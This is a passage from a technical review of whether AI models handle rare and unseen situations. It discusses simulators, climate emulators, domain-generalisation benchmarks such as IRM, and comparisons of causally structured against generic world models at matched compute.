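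A simulator trained only on ordinary driving has no such source. It can recombine elements of its recordings, for example by placing a cyclist from one behind a parked van from another, which may well expose faults in the driving software. But it cannot be relied on to reproduce a mechanism that its data do not contain. A car braking from 15 metres per second needs about 16 metres to stop on a dry road (friction coefficient around 0.7) and about 115 metres on ice (around 0.1). A simulator trained on dry roads might render the ice convincingly but still show the car stopping in 16 metres. Video generators already make errors of this kind when a prompt specifies the friction. Driving software trained in such a simulator would learn to brake far too late on ice, and training it on more of these simulated roads would reinforce the error.

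Climate emulators, which are fast AI imitations of climate models or weather records, show this inheritance directly. Gan Zhang (2026) found in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* that emulators trained on a physical model with too many hot days also produced too many, while one trained on ERA5 matched the number in ERA5. Researchers use emulators to simulate huge numbers of years and count the extremes. If a flood really happens once in 1,000 years but only once in 5,000 in the emulator, a million simulated years would contain about 200 floods. That is enough to estimate the emulator's flood frequency to within about 7%, but the estimate would still be five times too low. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) recommends the method for very rare rain and heat, but warns that an emulator may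 not generalise to conditions absent from its training period.

Some generators go beyond their training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model called StormGen on rainfall maps of southeast Texas, leaving out the 96 stretches of storm that were most extreme in duration and peak intensity combined, including Hurricane Harvey. They gave the model the opening rainfall of each omitted storm and asked for an extreme continuation. For a typical storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak.

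This is a better result than FourCastNet's, but the task was easier. StormGen was told to generate an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme. The remaining data may also have included storms that were very long or very intense but not both, in which case some of StormGen's success came from combining familiar properties in a new way. Its storms also tend to be too long and too wet. Its median forecast for Harvey's next 24 hours over two Houston watersheds was 268 mm of rain, against 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues recommend using the storms to test flood defences, but say the frequencies need calibration before they are used to estimate risk.

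Researchers can also use simulators to search for dangerous cases instead of waiting for them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that can calculate how changes to a storm's starting conditions affect the outcome. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the simulated storm turned west as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such a search can find events that nobody thought to request, but whether they are realistic depends on how well the model represents storms of that strength. Running the altered starting conditions through an independent physics-based model would be a useful check.

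### Fewer surprises or better responses

A system can become safer in rare situations without getting better at handling new ones. Let u be the share of situations that are of an unseen kind, and f the failure rate the first time the system encounters such a kind. The share of all situations that are failures on unseen kinds is then u·f. If u is 0.2% and f is 10%, that is one situation in 5,000. Collecting more data might halve u, and better generalisation might halve f. Either would reduce these failures to one in 10,000, so we can't tell from u·f alone which has happened.

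A company with a large fleet could measure the two separately. It would fix rules for sorting situations into kinds, estimate u from the kinds that appeared only once, and record how the system performed whenever a new kind arrived. If f fell steadily as the models and datasets grew, the system would be handling unseen kinds better, whereas if f stayed at 10%, scaling would only be covering more kinds. The company would have to record successes as well as failures, because a log of crashes and complaints leaves out the new situations that the car handled well.

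Removal experiments can test the same thing under controlled conditions. Researchers would need to define a kind of event by its mechanism and remove every example from the training data, since a model may learn enough from a storm in another ocean or an elephant in a wildlife film. They could then train copies of the model with none, ten, a hundred and a thousand examples of it, and repeat this at several model sizes with increasing amounts of ordinary data. If the copies trained without examples matched the others at larger scales, ordinary data would be enough at sufficient scale. If they still did worse, and ten examples closed most of the gap, collecting or simulating a few good examples would be a better use of money than further scaling.

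The final test has to come from outside the simulator that produced the training scenes. For a car, that could mean measuring its stopping distance on a real icy track.

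## Whether built-in causal structure beats scale in direct comparison

A model with built-in structure can win a comparison for reasons unrelated to the structure. Its designer may have trained it for longer or tried more settings on it than on the generic model. In a fair test, researchers give both models the same data, labels and computation, tune them equally, and fix the test shifts before seeing any results. They also include generic models of several sizes, because a structured model that beats a small network may lose to a larger one. Richens and Everitt's theorem can't replace such a test, because it shows that a robust agent has learned a causal model, not that the causal model had to be built in.

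Tuning is the easiest requirement to get wrong. Developers normally choose settings such as the learning rate by checking performance on held-out data. If that data comes from the test distribution, they are tuning the model to a distribution that was supposed to be unfamiliar. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers who use the test domain to choose them should disclose it.

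### Invariant risk minimisation

Domain generalisation means training on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and testing on another, such as sketches. The best-known causal method for this is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. It chooses a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w to minimise

Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_v Rₑ(v∘Φ) for every training environment e,

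where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. In other words, IRM keeps only features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

In the ice cream example, 83.5% of people in shorts buy ice cream in one region and 44.5% in the other, so no classifier based on shorts alone is best in both. If the data also include the weather, the share who buy is 90% in the sun and 25% out of it in both regions, and IRM can use this stable relationship. Without weather data, there is no such relationship for IRM to find.

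Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM, ordinary training on the pooled data and seven other methods on seven image datasets. They gave each method 20 random choices of settings per test domain and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. Ordinary training matched IRM and the other specialised methods. It also beat the best accuracies that earlier papers had reported:

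| Dataset | Best earlier result | Tuned ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Some of the improvement in this table probably came from scale. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used an 18-layer network, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used one with 50 layers because larger networks were known to generalise better. The comparison within their study is fairer, since all the methods used the same networks. Later results have been similar. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compared methods with default settings, and ordinary training averaged 60.6% across art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs, compared with 58.0% for IRM.

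Defenders of causal methods can object to the choice of datasets. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, in six of the seven, the domain changes how the images look but probably not their correct labels. For example, a sketch of a dog has the same label as a photo of one. IRM addresses relations that change between environments, so these datasets may give it little to correct.

### Predicting from causes alone

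Tables of personal data allow a more direct test, because researchers can sort the columns by whether they are likely to cause the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For diabetes, the columns they classed as causal included education and former smoking. They classed obesity as "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also affect weight. They classed high blood pressure as an effect.

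Models that used every column had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, on all 16 tasks, both in the domains they were trained on and in new ones. Models that used only causal columns did not lose less accuracy in new domains. Five tasks had columns that were effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal columns improved accuracy in new domains on all five. IRM and four other causal methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal columns.

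A small calculation shows why effects are hard to beat. Suppose the severity of a disease, Y, equals a known risk X plus noise with variance 1, and a symptom S equals Y plus further noise with variance 1. Predicting Y from X alone gives a squared error of 1. The best prediction from both is X + (S − X)/2, with an error of 0.5. Now suppose a new hospital's instrument reads the symptom too high by c. The error of the second predictor becomes

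0.5 + c²/4,

which is still below 1 unless c exceeds about 1.4. Causal features pay off only when the shift is large, and Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusion in simulations of their own.

Nastl and Hardt's result is also weaker evidence about causal knowledge than it seems. For hospital mortality, they could confidently label only 5 of 7,491 columns as causes, which falls short of a model of how patients die. On 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory but show that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. They put the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods to find real datasets where those methods succeed, and mention promising work on photographs of wild animals and on predicting hospital deaths after a change of records system.

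Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, offer a partial reconciliation. They study linear prediction with plenty of data from the old domain and a few labelled examples from the new one. Causal knowledge supplies a list of candidate predictors, such as one that uses only the causes of skin cancer and another that adds a symptom whose behaviour may or may not have changed. The new examples then serve to choose between them. Kostin and colleagues prove that this works if the best candidate's error in the new domain is lower than the others' by at least roughly

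log(number of candidates) / (number of new examples),

and that below this margin no algorithm can reliably exploit the list. In the example of the symptom, an offset of 3 makes the causes-only predictor better by 1.75, while an offset of 1.45 makes it better by only 0.026, so noticing the difference takes nearly 70 times as many examples.

When the margin is large, causal knowledge can considerably reduce the number of examples needed from the new domain. Learning a linear rule with d features to within an error of ε normally takes on the order of d/ε such examples. With suitable causal knowledge and enough data from the old domain, it takes on the order of d. For 20 features and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 20 examples instead of 2,000. More data could make up the difference, but the other 1,980 examples are often hard to collect after a sudden change.

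### Separate variables and new combinations

Builders of structured models also hoped that giving each hidden factor its own variable, known as disentanglement, would help models handle new combinations of factors. A model that stores shape and position separately should be able to draw a square on the right after seeing squares on the left and hearts on the right. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Lost in Latent Space*. To get the variables to separate, they trained models to redraw one image with a chosen property taken from another. Their typical models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for disentanglement.

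The models still failed on combinations left out of training. Shown a square on the right, they typically drew another shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct place. On a second dataset they coloured unfamiliar pills correctly but drew them as spheres. The fault could have been in the encoder, which turns an image into values of the hidden variables, or in the decoder, which turns those values back into an image. Montero and colleagues found that the encoder was already assigning the wrong values to new combinations, often values that overlapped with those of familiar ones. Its variables were separate only for the images it had trained on.

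This resembles the behaviour of Kang and colleagues' generic video models, which turned blue balls into squares but improved greatly when the training set covered more combinations. The results show that a high disentanglement score is a poor substitute for testing the combinations themselves, but they don't show which kind of model needs fewer combinations, because nobody ran both kinds on the same task.

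### When the designer knows the variables

Models with built-in causal structure do better than generic ones when researchers supply the right variables. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compared causal and generic models that had the same number of parameters and used one small network per variable. The causal models could use only a variable's direct causes to predict it, while the generic ones could use all the other variables. The data came from simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables, and the tests used interventions that were absent from training.

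With little training data, the causal models predicted better, especially in large systems with few connections. At 1,000 samples the averages were about equal, but generic models could make serious errors when predicting the cause of a variable that someone had set by hand. For example, a model that estimates air pressure partly from a barometer will be wrong when somebody forces the needle down. The causal model avoids this error because it never uses the barometer to estimate pressure, but it also ignores useful evidence when nobody has touched the needle. A version that used both causes and effects had the best average of all. This fits what Nastl and Hardt found, and it means that a benchmark reporting only averages will tend to favour the generic model.

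Madapathi's *Outcome-Aware Agents*, from October 2026, extends this kind of comparison to choosing actions. A planner uses a model to simulate each of six possible actions and rejects those that would push a safety variable past its limit within three steps. Madapathi scores planners by their excess safety violations, on a scale where a planner with the true simulator scores 0 and one that assumes actions have no effect scores 1. If those two planners broke the limit 10% and 30% of the time, a planner that scored 0.25 would break it 15% of the time.

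On systems with ten variables, the causal model scored 0.25 and the best generic model 0.31. This difference is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. When actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training, the causal model scored 0.18 and the best generic model 0.28, and the causal model was safer in 13 of 15 runs. The generic models had help in both tests, because the planner wrote the values set by each action directly into their predictions. The causal model's sparse graph seems to account for much of its remaining advantage. With every connection allowed, it scored 0.30 on the first test and 0.27 on the second, about the same as the best generic model.

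The study also varied the amount of training data on three of the systems, so we can ask how much extra data would give the same benefit as the built-in structure. The best generic model here was a simple network that had to learn the effects of actions from the data. Lower scores are better.

| Training steps | Causal, one variable set | Generic, one variable set | Causal, two set | Generic, two set |
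|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

For familiar actions, five times as much data made up for the missing causal structure. The generic model scored 0.19 after 10,000 steps, and the causal model 0.22 after 2,000 (lower is better). For unfamiliar pairs of actions, the generic model still did worse with five times as much data, scoring 0.27 against 0.15. It needed twenty times as much to draw level, with 0.27 after 10,000 steps against the causal model's 0.29 after 500. Part of the generic model's disadvantage on these pairs comes from how it represented actions, since writing the values in directly cut the gap at 2,000 steps from 0.26 to 0.14.

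The advantage disappeared when the causal model had to learn its own variables. With ten learned hidden variables in place of the observed ones, it scored 0.68, worse than every generic model. Setting the third observed variable meant setting the third hidden one, though nothing in training made the two correspond. Removing the pressure towards a sparse graph lowered the score to 0.35, close to the generic models, so imposing a sparse graph on the wrong variables caused much of the damage. Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network also depended on its designers knowing in advance which two positions mattered.

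This small, single-author study tested seven simulated systems whose equations have the same form as the causal model. Madapathi did not tune the generic models for the study and calls the setting the most favourable one for the causal approach. He has also withdrawn a much larger claim from an earlier version, that the causal model had 36 times fewer safety violations than a transformer. The causal model in that version had learned a graph with no connections, and the transformer had failed mainly because the dangerous actions used values outside its training range. With values inside that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The correction makes the new numbers more credible, but it also shows how easily a flawed test can produce an impressive result for causal structure.

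### Adding structure to larger models

Hardly anyone can afford to train a large video model twice, with and without causal structure, so researchers instead attach a structured component to an existing model. *PHANTOM* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) freezes the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 and adds a second branch that predicts the physical state of the scene while the original branch generates the picture. The "physical state" is the output of the video encoder V-JEPA 2, so it is a learned summary with no separate variables for mass or friction.

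| Test | Wan2.2 | Phantom |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPhy, physically plausible videos | 25.2% | 37.9% |
| VideoPhy-2, physically plausible videos | 69.2% | 71.7% |
| Physics-IQ, match to real footage from one frame | 22.1 | 29.6 |
| VBench-2, diversity | 64.7 | 46.0 |

The gains in physics are substantial on two of the three tests, but diversity falls. Phantom also has extra parameters and trained for two passes through about 400,000 videos, whereas the Wan2.2 in the table is the original model with no further training. The comparison therefore doesn't match compute, and it can't separate the effect of a physical state from that of a bigger model with more training. When Shen and colleagues replaced V-JEPA 2, which they had chosen for how well it represents physics, with another video encoder, the VideoPhy score barely changed, from 37.9% to 37.6%. This adds to the doubt about whether the physical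 state caused the gains. A better control would keep the training the same but have the second branch predict something unrelated to physics.

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to causal structure in the strict sense. Their module arranges a world model's hidden variables in a causal graph, and they attached it to eight small world models in four simulated settings. They then changed something in a scene, such as the position of a planet, and had the model pick the correct outcome from a set of candidates. In the setting with three bodies under gravity, the module raised the average share of correct first choices from 12% to 24%, and from about 11% to 41% for two of the models. Across all 32 pairings of model and setting, it improved results in 21, worsened them in 10 and made no difference in one. It sometimes badly damaged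 ordinary prediction. In a chemistry simulation, one model's accuracy at predicting the next step fell from 99.5% to 16%.

Each pair used the same data splits and random seeds, but only the causal versions went through additional training stages and received labels taken from the simulator's true state. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, one generic model scored 11.5% on the gravity test, and the full causal version scored 31.0%. Bypassing the causal module but keeping the rest of the new training still gave 27.7%, or about 83% of the gain. Most of the improvement in predicting the effects of interventions in this experiment therefore came from the training around the module. The module did help with ordinary prediction, where accuracy was 91% with it and 80% without.

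### Matched compute on held-out interventions

Neither experiment made a comparison that could decide between structure and scale. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, warns against treating a good score for continuing a video as evidence that a model can handle interventions, because passive prediction leaves their effects undetermined. Kim proposes testing models on interventions held out of training, by substituting one action for another, changing an object, or asking about delayed effects.

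A direct test of structure against scale would match the models' compute. A laboratory could train a structured and a generic world model on the same recordings of actions, at four or five compute budgets, each ten times the last. The structured model's budget would have to include the compute used to train everything it relies on, such as a pretrained encoder, and both models would get any labels from a simulator. A third model would have the same extra module and training stages but no causal constraints, to separate the effect of the constraints from that of the module's size. The laboratory would publish the list of held-out interventions before training began, and report the worst cases as well as the average, because the failures that Scherrer and colleagues found did not show up in the average.

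The result would be a curve of error against compute for each model. Suppose both errors fall as C^(−0.1), where C is the compute, and the structured model's error is always 20% lower. The generic model could then match it with 1.25¹⁰, or about 9, times the compute, so the structure would be useful, but a laboratory with enough compute could do without it. If the curves met at larger amounts of compute, scale would have replaced the structure. If the generic curve levelled off while the structured one kept falling, the structure would be reducing error in a way that more compute could not.
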